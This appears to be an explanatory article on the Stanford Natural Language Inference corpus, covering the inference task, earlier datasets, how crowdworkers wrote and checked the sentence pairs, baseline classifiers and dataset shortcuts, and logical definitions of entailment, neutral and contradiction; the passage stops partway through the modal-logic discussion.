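# The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus and the neural models trained on it

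## The inference task and why it needed a large corpus

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, is ruled out by it, or neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), about 570,000 English sentence pairs for training and testing programs on this task. Dozens of research groups have since published results on SNLI.

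In the instructions for the people who wrote the sentences, Bowman and colleagues used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave one hypothesis for each of the three labels:

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so this is definitely true. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but nothing settles it. |
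| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

The order of the two sentences matters. If two dogs are running through a field, there must be animals outdoors, but animals outdoors might be cows. The label applies to the pair rather than to the hypothesis alone, so a sentence about pets on a couch can be a contradiction only relative to a premise.

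### Why researchers treat inference as a test of meaning

One argument for the task comes from philosophy of language. On a common view, understanding a sentence means knowing under what circumstances it would be true. A program that has the truth conditions of two sentences should be able to tell whether the second could be false while the first is true. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) start from this view in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* and conclude that checking entailments is a crucial challenge for any system meant to handle meaning. Bowman and colleagues go further and hold that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to questions of entailment and contradiction in context.

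Inference also matters in practice, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and many applications have to recognise it however it is worded. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, give the example of a program that has to answer "Who painted 'The Scream'?" from a news item about the theft of a famous painting by Edvard Munch. It has to recognise that the news item entails "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". Search, summarisation and the grading of machine translations involve the same problem in other forms, so one generic test could serve all of them.

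Word matching alone should not be enough to succeed at the inference task. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) gives an example. The premise "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" contradicts "Anne is less cheerful than Bob" and entails "Bob is less cheerful than Anne". The two hypotheses need opposite labels but contain the same six words, so a program that ignores word order cannot tell them apart.

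The format is also convenient because a system only has to pick one of three labels, which is easier to grade than the text a translation or summarisation system produces. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the overview of a later competition, says that doing well at the task requires handling nearly the full complexity of language understanding, and that the form of the task suits a broad range of models. The second claim is plainly right, but whether the first is true depends on the sentence pairs in the test.

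### How a program learns the task, and how researchers score it

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. In machine learning, a training procedure gradually adjusts numbers in the program, called parameters, so that its answers agree better with a set of labelled examples, and nobody has to write its rules by hand. A neural network is a program of this kind that passes numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and it can have a great many parameters. According to the Stanford NLP Group's web page for the data, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the best small network that Bowman and colleagues tried in 2015 had about 220,000 parameters, not counting the numbers that represent individual words.

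With so many parameters a network can come to fit its examples without picking up anything that carries over to new ones, rather as a student can memorise the answers to last year's exam. The name for this is overfitting. To detect it, researchers divide the data into three parts:

- The training set is the part from which the program learns. In SNLI it has 550,152 pairs.
- The development set, 10,000 pairs, is for decisions along the way. Bowman and colleagues stopped training their networks when performance on it no longer improved.
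- The test set, another 10,000 pairs, stays out of both processes and supplies the score that researchers publish.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the program's label matches the gold label (the one counted as correct). An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless we know what a program could score without reading the sentences. SNLI has almost equal numbers of the three labels, so guessing at random gives about 33%. Other datasets are less balanced, and in the one that Marelli and colleagues built, a program that always answers "neutral" is right on 56.7% of pairs.

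The size of the test set matters as well. On a balanced yes-or-no test of 800 pairs, a program has to score above 53.5% to be significantly better than chance at the conventional 5% level. With 10,000 pairs, the threshold falls to about 51%.

### What existed before 2015

Most of the earlier labelled data came from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, which began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. Human annotators paired short news texts with hypotheses, and competing systems had to determine whether each text entailed its hypothesis. From 2008, systems could also be asked to distinguish contradictions from undecidable cases.

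These datasets took slow, careful work. In the first round, two people judged each pair, and the organisers threw out the roughly 20% on which the judges disagreed, then another 13% that looked controversial. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, report that an expert could create and label about six pairs an hour. At that rate, a corpus the size of SNLI would take one person some 95,000 hours, or nearly fifty years of full-time work. The first five rounds together produced fewer than 7,000 pairs, and in each round the organisers released no more than 800 for developing systems.

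According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), most systems scored between 50 and 60%, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%, and more sophisticated methods did not help much. A program that measured only how many words the two texts shared scored 56.8%, as good as or better than several systems that used logical provers.

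The best accuracy rose to 80% in the third round, then fell to 73.5% by the fifth. Bentivogli and colleagues suspect that the third round was the easiest. In its data, hypotheses that followed from the text shared about 71% of their words with it, compared with 54% for those that did not. A program that only counted shared words scored 62.4%, more than the median competitor. Programs could therefore get right answers by means other than inference even before SNLI.

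SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) was larger, at about 10,000 pairs. About half were for training (4,934 by the organisers' count, 4,500 according to Bowman and colleagues). Marelli and colleagues built the dataset by simplifying descriptions of photographs and videos, then applying transformations with predictable effects. For example, they turned "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" into a near-paraphrase (hunting for food), a negation (not hunting for fish) and a scrambled version in which a fish hunts for a turtle. They then paired the resulting sentences in various combinations, and ten people judged each pair.

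People therefore assigned the labels, but the sentences followed set rules, which left detectable patterns. One competing team found that checking only for negative words such as "not" identified 86.4% of the contradictions. Marelli and colleagues wrote that several teams had deliberately exploited such regularities, and that future releases should control for them.

The Denotation Graph data included large training sets, of 290,000 and 400,000 items. *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) built them from about 32,000 photographs with five captions each. Four captions of a photograph served as premises, and a short phrase, derived by rule from the captions in the collection, served as the hypothesis. The method needs no human judge, because a pair counted as positive if the phrase could be derived from the photograph's remaining caption.

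But a phrase can be true of a photograph without following from four descriptions of it. One positive example in the data has four captions about a man working at a computer and the hypothesis "man sit". He is probably sitting, but none of the captions mentions it. Three people checked a sample that included 200 positive items and found that only 55% of the positive hypotheses could be inferred from the premises alone. The data also had just two labels, with no separate one for contradiction.

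### Why these datasets could not train a neural network

Results on SICK show most clearly why the task needed a large corpus. Bowman and colleagues used SICK to train a network that reads each sentence word by word. It overfitted severely, with 100.0% accuracy on the training pairs and 71.3% on the test pairs. The same kind of network trained on SNLI scored 84.8% on its training set and 77.6% on the test set, a gap of about 7 points instead of 29.

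A further experiment suggests that the network could handle SICK if it had more training data. Bowman and colleagues took the network they had already trained on SNLI and continued its training on SICK. Its accuracy on the SICK test set rose to 80.8%, compared with 84.6% for the best hand-engineered system. The same method failed when they applied it to the third RTE dataset. That dataset's 800 training pairs, which came from news text rather than captions, were too few for the network to adapt, and no variant they tried was competitive.

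The Denotation Graph data was large enough to train a neural network, but close to half of its "yes" answers were not inferences from the premises, so the network would have learned from many wrong labels. Bowman and colleagues thought it suitable only as a supplement to other training data. They also objected that the human-labelled datasets often left it unclear whether two sentences were about the same event. They wanted human sentences and human labels in a quantity that only automatic methods had reached, and they got them by paying a large number of online workers to write hypotheses for existing photo captions.

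### From words to three probabilities

A neural network operates on numbers, so each word must first be converted into numbers. The standard solution is to represent each word with a word vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. As Young and colleagues explain, the idea is that expressions which appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

The simplest version counts how often other words occur near a given word. In an invented example, "dog" occurs near "bark", "leash" and "sofa" 8, 6 and 1 times, "puppy" 4, 3 and 1 times, and "couch" 0, 1 and 7 times. Each word's counts form a vector. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when the words have no nearby words in common. The cosine is 0.995 for "dog" and "puppy" and 0.183 for "dog" and "couch".

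Vectors used in practice are longer and come from far more text. Bowman and colleagues started with GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers each, and adjusted them during training on SNLI. Starting with such vectors helps when labeled data is scarce, because a network can treat "puppy" much like "dog" the first time the word appears in its input. The raw text used to produce the vectors doesn't need annotators.

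But words can be used similarly without one entailing the other. "More" and "less" appear in much the same contexts, yet swapping them reverses the label in the example of Anne and Bob. Even with word vectors, the network still has to learn from labelled pairs how the words of two sentences relate to each other. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that in 2015 it was an open question whether networks could learn the full range of such inferences.

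After its intermediate layers the network arrives at three scores, one per label. They can be any numbers, including negative ones. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, and E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Suppose their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change them.

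Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the gold label. Accuracy measures only how often the most probable label is correct, so a correct prediction with a probability of 0.665 counts as much as one with 0.999.

### What a high score might mean

By 2021, the highest accuracy on the Stanford NLP Group's list of published SNLI results was 93.1%. Taken at face value, this exceeds human performance, since a single annotator agrees with the gold label 89.0% of the time.

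Language researchers have mostly judged understanding by behaviour on tasks that seem to require it, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes. A program that understood both sentences would presumably do well on SNLI, but doing well shows understanding only if there is no easier way to get the same labels, as there was with SICK and the third RTE round. Kiela and colleagues make a more general complaint in the opening of a 2021 paper, which Potts reproduces in the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*. They say that models that beat estimates of human performance on a benchmark go on to fail simple examples made to challenge them.

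The labels are also a somewhat doubtful measure of inference, because they record what most people accept rather than what logically follows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and considers it reasonable for studying how entailment works in everyday language. Some of those 93 points may come from working out what one sentence implies about another, and some from patterns that happen to give the same answers.

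## How the sentence pairs were written and checked

SNLI's labels record people's judgments, so they depend on what those people read and what the researchers asked them to do. Bowman and colleagues had a large group of online workers write the hypotheses and a much smaller group judge about a tenth of the resulting pairs.

### The captions

Nearly all the premises come from Flickr30k, the caption collection behind the Denotation Graph data. Young and colleagues built it by paying online workers to describe photographs from Flickr, mainly of people in everyday activities. The photographs in an earlier, smaller version came from Flickr groups such as "Dogs in Action" and "Outdoor Activities", according to the *Dataset Card for SNLI* on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. This helps explain why so many SNLI sentences are about dogs, children and sports.

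The Flickr30k captions were written by strangers to the photographers. These workers knew only what they could see, so they wrote fairly literal descriptions, which give a second writer something to draw inferences from. A photographer might instead label a picture "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", which describes almost nothing in it.

About 4,000 pairs have premises from a different collection, Visual Genome, which Bowman and colleagues used in a pilot study. These pairs appear only in the training set.

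### Writing three hypotheses

About 2,500 people wrote the sentences through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw a caption but not its photograph. They were instructed to use only the caption and what they knew about the world to write three alternative captions for the same photo: one that is definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. In the example they were given, the caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the three answers described animals outdoors, puppies running after a stick and pets on a couch.

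These instructions did not use the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Each hypothesis got its label from the box in which the worker typed it, so the worker wrote and labelled it in one step. This also guaranteed nearly equal numbers of the three labels.

Bowman and colleagues withheld the photographs so that the text alone would determine the label. A writer who could see the picture might put "The dogs are brown" in the first box, although the caption doesn't mention their colour. The Denotation Graph data had this flaw. Asking about a single photo also gave writers a reason to treat both sentences as descriptions of the same scene.

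Workers could write a noun phrase instead of a full sentence, with no minimum length. A page of frequently asked questions ruled out some shortcuts, such as reusing one sentence for many captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues report in the slides *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions* that they updated this page about ten times to discourage overly regular data, evidently because they noticed during collection that some workers were settling into habits. They also discarded about 100 problem pairs, including some whose source caption was a complaint that the image had not loaded.

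Workers earned an average of about $0.16 per task, according to Bowman's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* (2016). If each task covered one caption, writing the whole corpus took about 190,000 tasks and cost roughly $30,000 in wages. Bowman could not accurately measure how long a task took, but says that workers on online forums described both the pay and the task positively.

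### Whether writing was the best method

Paying 2,500 people to invent sentences for the same small task is risky because they may do it in similar ways. Alternatively, a computer can find pairs of existing sentences, and people can just label them. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared the two approaches on news and Wikipedia text in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*.

In the first approach, workers wrote three hypotheses per premise, much as for SNLI. In the second, one program searched for similar sentences in the same kind of text, and another translated foreign-language Wikipedia sentences into English and paired them with their English counterparts. Workers then labelled each pair. For each kind of text, every method had the same budget, which paid for about 3,000 written examples or more than 6,000 labelled ones.

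Vania and colleagues used each dataset to train RoBERTa, a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and tested the resulting networks on nine sets of inference problems. The networks trained on written hypotheses averaged 56.6% (news) and 53.6% (Wikipedia). Those trained on automatically paired sentences averaged between 48.7% and 53.8%, despite having twice as many examples. The search method therefore did about as well as writing on Wikipedia text, but no automatic method did better overall, either on these problems or on the other language tasks they tested.

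Automatic pairing also introduced patterns. In the news pairs that the search program found, a premise and an entailed hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words, compared with 22% for contradictions. When people wrote the hypotheses, the figures were 24% and 18%. A classifier could therefore gain more from counting shared words in the automatically found pairs.

These experiments did not use photo captions, so they are only indirect evidence about SNLI, but they suggest that the writing protocol was a reasonable choice. The protocol had also become more expensive by then. Vania and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour and paid 30 to 40 cents per hypothesis, while SNLI workers earned an average of about 5 cents per hypothesis if a task meant three sentences.

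### Checking the labels

In the second stage, Bowman and colleagues had four other workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. Each of these pairs therefore has five labels, including its writer's.

Under the instructions for this stage, the second caption is "definitely correct" if it fits every photo that the first caption fits, "maybe correct" if it fits only some of them, and "definitely incorrect" if it fits none. For the first caption "A kitten with spots is playing with yarn", the examples were "A cat is playing" (definitely correct), a kitten playing with yarn on a sofa (maybe correct) and "A puppy is playing with yarn" (definitely incorrect). The last answer is right only if the photo does not show a kitten and a puppy playing together.

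At first any worker with a good enough approval record could take part, but some guessed at random. The researchers deleted that work and restricted the task to about 30 people they trusted. They also labelled one in 250 tasks themselves and paid a $1 bonus for each answer that matched theirs, up to $5 per task.

A label became the gold label if at least three of five people, the writer and four checkers, chose it. In one example from the slides, the premise is "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages", and the writer wrote "Two woman are holding packages" as a definitely true hypothesis. Three checkers agreed and one chose neutral, so the gold label is entailment by four votes to one.

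In about 2% of cases, the five people's votes split two, two and one across the three labels, so no label got three votes. These pairs remain in the published files without a gold label. In another 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the writer's.

The check covered all 20,000 development and test pairs but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs, so about 93% of the training labels come only from the person who wrote the sentence. If the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, a vote would have changed or removed about one training label in eleven. Training can tolerate some wrong labels, and Bowman and colleagues concentrated the checking on the development and test sets, where errors would have distorted the published scores.

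A later check suggests that most of the labels are sound, but that the request for a "definitely true" sentence was the hardest of the three to fulfil. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave several language models almost the same writing instructions and examined 300 of the original SNLI pairs for comparison. They agreed with 96% of the contradiction labels and 95% of the neutral labels, but only 87% of the entailment labels.

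### The finished corpus

Researchers normally leave out the pairs without a gold label, as Bowman recommends for the test set. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, give the numbers that remain:

| Part | Pairs published | Pairs with a label to train on or score against |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 550,152 | 549,367 |
| Development | 10,000 | 9,842 |
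| Test | 10,000 | 9,824 |

Accuracy on SNLI is normally measured on 9,824 test pairs, so one percentage point is about 98 pairs. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a classifier cannot do well on a test pair by having trained on the same premise.

Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses average 8.3. Bowman and colleagues observed that workers tended to write just enough to make the label clear, most often about seven words. An automatic parser classified 74.0% of the premises and 88.9% of the hypotheses as complete sentences. Most of the others are noun phrases such as "An older and younger man smiling". The corpus contains 37,026 distinct words.

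### What the pairs ask of a reader

To find out what kinds of inference the workers had produced, Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, described a hand count of 100 random test pairs. A pair could fall into several categories or none. Some of the results were:

| What the pair involves | Pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 47 | 17 | 18 | 12 |
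| A word and its counterpart that entail or exclude each other | 28 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| An added adjective or adverb | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| An added prepositional phrase | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A hypothesis of the form "There is X" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A pronoun that refers back to the premise | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two unrelated sentences | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An added negation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a sample of 100, the figure of 47 could easily be ten points too high or too low for the whole corpus, and Bowman offers the counts only as very rough estimates. Even so, the pairs clearly often rely on everyday knowledge. In one of Bowman's examples, inferring "A girl is playing in snow" from "A girl makes a snow angel" requires knowing how people make snow angels.

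The dissertation, which counts 49 such pairs instead of 47, works through a harder example. The premise describes two children in tan coats embracing, and the hypothesis is "Two kids are running down a highway". People readily call this a contradiction, but neither sentence contains a word that rules out the other. Bowman fills the gap with three unstated premises:

1. Two people who are embracing face each other.
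2. Someone who is running moves in the direction they are facing.
3. Two people who are embracing cannot move in two different directions.

Together, these imply that the children cannot be running. If they were holding hands instead, the first step would fail and the label might change to neutral. All three premises are facts about bodies rather than about English. A classifier that gets such pairs right must have learned either something about the world or something that correlates with the right answer.

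The 28 pairs in the second row contain relations between words that a dictionary could supply, such as the contrast between a yellow flower in the premise and a blue one in the hypothesis. Such a relation rarely determines the label by itself. Eleven of the 28 pairs are neutral because the hypothesis also adds something that the premise does not establish.

Bowman also looked for shortcuts that workers might have taken. Workers could have produced contradictions by adding "not", as in many SICK pairs, but only 1.4% of SNLI test hypotheses contain a "not" or "n't" that the premise lacks, and only 45.4% of those are contradictions. Another 3.8% begin with "There is" or "There are" and then name something from the premise, and 64.4% of these are entailments. Simple edits to the premise predict the label better but are also rare. Workers made 2.5% of test hypotheses purely by deleting words from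 the premise, and 98% of these are entailments. They made 0.6% purely by adding words, and 81% of these are neutral.

These patterns cover at most 8.3% of the test set, so even a program that recognised all of them would gain little. In 2016 Bowman wrote that he had been unable to find any significant property of the data that a model could exploit, but he had mainly looked for fixed templates and simple edits to the premise. Other researchers later took up the separate question of whether the choice of words in the hypothesis reveals the label.

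### What captions leave out

A caption describes one visible moment, mostly in the present tense. For this reason, Bowman writes in his post, tense, the order of events, opinions and beliefs do not show up in SNLI. For example, a person describing a photograph would not write "She thinks the dog has run away."

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, put numbers on this when they presented MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. They counted how many development pairs in each corpus contained certain kinds of words:

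| Kind of word | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs (such as "should") | under 1% | 28% |
| Verbs of belief (such as "think") | under 1% | 19% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% |
| Time terms (such as "today") | 19% | 36% |
| Quantifiers (such as "all" and "few") | 33% | 63% |

Williams and colleagues concluded that belief, modality and reasoning about time are too rare in SNLI to affect scores. This is hard to dispute for belief and modality. The conclusion is weaker for time, since almost a fifth of the pairs contain a time term, although the label doesn't necessarily depend on that term.

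Workers also wrote three hypotheses per premise for MultiNLI, following instructions worded for each kind of text. The researchers expected more disagreement about abstract material and were surprised that workers agreed almost as much as they had on SNLI. So the protocol can produce consistent labels without premises that describe photographs, and SNLI's narrow range comes from its premises.

### Classifiers without neural networks

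Before training networks on the corpus, Bowman and colleagues tested older methods, starting with programs from the Excitement Open Platform, a toolkit for recognising entailment. These programs gave only two answers, "entailed" or "not entailed", so always choosing the second would score 66% on SNLI. A program that measured how many word changes would turn one sentence into the other scored 71.9%. The best one, which could also look up relations between words in databases such as WordNet, scored 75.0%. Bowman later took these modest results as a sign that the data had no patterns simple enough for existing programs to exploit.

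The second approach was a linear classifier for all three labels. It describes each sentence pair by a list of features, most of which are yes-or-no facts such as whether the hypothesis contains the word "couch". Every feature has a weight for each label, and the score of a label is the sum over the features:

$$z_\ell = \sum_f w_{\ell,f}\, x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the value of feature $f$ (1 or 0 for a yes-or-no feature) and $w_{\ell,f}$ is its weight for label $\ell$. Training adjusts the weights, but the classifier has no intermediate layers, so it cannot form new features. Bowman and colleagues gave it six kinds of features.

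Three of these are unlexicalized, which means that they ignore which particular words occur. They are the difference in length between the sentences, the number and share of words in common, and BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of up to four words. The other three are lexicalized:

- Hypothesis words: one feature for each word and each bigram (two adjacent words) in the hypothesis.
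- Cross-unigrams: one feature for each pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech.
- Cross-bigrams: one feature for each pairing of a premise bigram with a hypothesis bigram whose second words have the same part of speech.

In the sentence pair about dogs in a field and pets on a couch, "running" with "sitting" is a cross-unigram, while "are running" with "are sitting" and "a field" with "a couch" are cross-bigrams. If the training pairs that match "are running" with "are sitting" are mostly contradictions, the classifier gives that feature a high weight for contradiction, which makes it more likely to label later pairs with the same feature as contradictions. The extra word in a bigram also lets the classifier detect small changes in context. If the premise has "is sleeping" and the hypothesis has "not sleeping", the cross-unigram pairs only "sleeping" with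 "sleeping", but the cross-bigram includes the negation.

The accuracies on SNLI were:

| Features | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unlexicalized only | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| All except cross-bigrams | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| All six kinds | 99.7% | 78.2% |

Length and overlap alone do better than the 33% expected from guessing, but not by enough to be very useful. Nearly all the remaining accuracy comes from information about which words occur. The full classifier overfits heavily. There are so many possible pairs of bigrams that many must occur only once or twice in training, and the classifier can use those to memorise individual examples. It still did slightly better on the test set than the best neural network of the 2015 experiments, which scored 77.6%.

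Bowman and colleagues found this surprising, since the lexicalized classifier cannot match parts of one sentence to parts of the other and captures word order only within bigrams. Its early training suggests how it succeeded. After just 100 training pairs, it already outperformed the unlexicalized classifier, and its highest-weighted features included "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, and "a banana" with "person eating", both as signs of entailment. Neither inference is valid, since people also play indoors and a banana can appear in a scene without anyone eating it. But most of the photographs show outdoor scenes, and a person pictured with a banana is probably eating it. The classifier had learned what tends to be true in Flickr photographs, which raises its score on this test just as inference does.

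The classifier's mistakes fit this account. One premise describes a man in padded arm protection "being bitten by a German shepherd dog", and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". The classifier labeled the pair entailment, as did all the neural networks in the study. The words match well, but the hypothesis reverses who bit whom. Six words separate "man" from "bitten" in the premise, so no bigram connects them.

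The 78.2% is even harder to interpret because the first kind of lexicalized feature, the words and bigrams of the hypothesis, does not involve the premise. Any accuracy these features add cannot come from comparing the two sentences. Bowman and colleagues published no result for a classifier that used only these features.

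## What entailment, contradiction and neutral mean in SNLI

The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had no definition of entailment to follow. For entailment, they had to write a caption that is "definitely a true description of the photo", and they decided for themselves what counted as definite. The resulting labels often, but not always, match what a logician would say.

### Logical and commonsense entailment

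In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every case in which the premise is true. How strict this definition is depends on which cases count. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* distinguishes formal entailment from semantic entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference still works with any other adjectives in place of "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight", because the inference works only if we hold the meanings of the words fixed.

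Some SNLI pairs meet the semantic standard. One example in the slides by Bowman and colleagues has the premise "A white dog with long hair jumps to catch a red and green ..." and the hypothesis "An animal is jumping to catch an object". Anyone who knows what the words mean can see that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

The snow angel pair, by contrast, is not a logical entailment. In the fuller version that Bowman (2016) showed to a Stanford class, a girl in a red coat is making a snow angel, and the hypothesis is "A girl outside plays in the snow". But she could be in an indoor ski hall, or she could be an actress filming a scene rather than playing. The premise would then be true and the hypothesis false. Bowman notes that such pairs are beyond pure natural logic, a method that derives conclusions directly from sentences, for instance by replacing a word with a more general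 one.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee a strict entailment. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", all five people accepted "Some men are playing a sport" as an entailment, although the males could be boys. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that SNLI's entailments are not logically strict and include commonsense background assumptions.

Philosophers call an inference deductively valid if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and defeasibly valid if the premise only gives good grounds for the conclusion. *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, by Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh, gives the defeasible example of inferring rain from wet streets, which fails if a cleaning crew has just passed. The paper argues that MultiNLI's instructions do not match its pairs,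 because the instructions suggest deduction by asking for something "definitely correct", while the pairs are defeasible. SNLI's instructions have nearly the same wording, and the snow angel pair has the same problem.

Alternatively, we can treat the snow angel inference as a deduction with an unstated premise, such as "people make snow angels outdoors, for fun". Bowman analyzed the example of the embracing children on the highway this way. This keeps the logical definition, but the label then depends on background facts that nobody has written down and that two readers may not share.

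Neutral means that the caption doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, though the photo may well do so. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) took 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral and had five people judge each one twice, first with the caption and later with the photo in its place. The majority label changed for 51.1% of the pairs. For 27 pairs, all five people agreed on one label for the caption and on a different one for the photo. The rate for SNLI as a whole could be quite different, because the researchers chose equal numbers of pairs that an earlier dataset had labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction relative to the photo.

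### One event or two

Contradiction is harder to judge because it can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and a second sentence that puts the sinking in the Atlantic. The label should be contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, since they cannot both be true, but neutral if they may be about different boats, since then both can be true. Linguists call this a question of coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

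A corpus needs one policy for all its pairs on whether the two sentences must describe the same event, and both of the obvious policies give bad results. If the sentences don't have to describe the same event, "A man is asleep" doesn't contradict "A man is awake", because they could be about different men. Only sweeping claims such as "No boat has ever sunk" could contradict anything, and people rarely write those.

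If we assume that the two sentences always describe the same event, the sentences about the boats contradict each other, as most people would expect. But a sentence reporting Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court then also contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Most people would call these two sentences unrelated.

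References to people, places and objects cause the same problem. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if "the city" refers to New York, but the pair is neutral if it could refer to another city. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) point out in *Local Textual Inference* that the first RTE challenge dealt with part of this problem by assuming that the same description always refers to the same thing. This assumption works for a name like "Tony Hall", but its meaning is less clear for "a boat".

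### What a single photo settles

SNLI defines its labels in terms of photos instead of events. Under the instructions for the workers who checked the labels, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis fits every photo that the premise fits, and contradicts it if the hypothesis fits none of those photos.

A photo of a boat sinking in the Pacific is not a photo of one sinking in the Atlantic, so the boat pair is a contradiction. The Supreme Court pair is still a contradiction. In their slides, Bowman and colleagues reword it as two captions, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg being appointed to the US Supreme Court" and "A man eating a sandwich for lunch", and conclude that these belong to different photos. The label no longer seems strange, because people can easily see that one photo would not have both captions. According to Bowman, using captions made a logically consistent definition of contradiction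 possible.

Taken literally, though, that definition produces fewer contradictions than the workers marked. A man in the back row of the ceremony could be eating a sandwich, and a photo could then fit both captions. All five people chose contradiction for "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road", although a wide enough shot could include both. People evidently assume that a caption covers whatever is important in the picture. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, call this an implicit closed-world assumption and leave studying its effects to future work.

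Bowman and colleagues say that the photo scenario greatly reduces the coreference problem but doesn't completely solve it. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker could reasonably assume that dog is the main subject of the picture, with no other dogs around, and write a contradiction about it. Caption writers usually make the main thing in the picture the subject of the sentence, and the workers mostly did the same in their hypotheses, so if the premise and hypothesis both start with "A man", they probably refer to the same man.

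This is less reliable for crowded scenes. If the premise is about two dogs running and the hypothesis is "A dog is asleep", the hypothesis could be about a third dog. Numbers are also ambiguous. A picture of three running dogs contains two running dogs, but someone who writes "two dogs" normally suggests there are no more. Zaenen and colleagues discuss the similar case of a woman who says she has four children. The suggestion that she has only four is a conversational implicature, which a speaker can withdraw without contradiction ("in fact, five"). SNLI's instructions to workers don't specify whether a caption with such a misleading number still "fits" the photo.

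### Three readings of the labels

Researchers often assume that the labels obey logical rules, for example that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Blanck and colleagues show that whether some of these rules hold depends on how we define the labels. They compare three definitions, using two symbols from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. $\Box$ means "in every possible situation" and $\Diamond$ means "in at least one possible situation". The arrow in $P \to H$ stands for the material conditional, which is false only if $P$ is true and $H$ is false.

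| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | $P \to H$ | $P \to \neg H$ | $\neg(P \to H) \wedge \neg(P \to \neg H)$ |
| Strict conditional | $\Box(P \to H)$ | $\Box(P \to \neg H)$ | $\Diamond(P \wedge H) \wedge \Diamond(P \wedge \neg H)$ |
| Existential import | $\Diamond P \wedge \Box(P \to H)$ | $\Diamond P \wedge \Box(P \to \neg H)$ | neither of the other two |

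The material conditional, which some earlier papers used, cannot define the SNLI labels. Under it, a pair with premise $P$ and hypothesis $H$ would be neutral only if $P \to H$ and $P \to \neg H$ were both false. The first is false only if $H$ is false, and the second only if $H$ is true, so no pair could be neutral. But about a third of the pairs in SNLI are labeled neutral.

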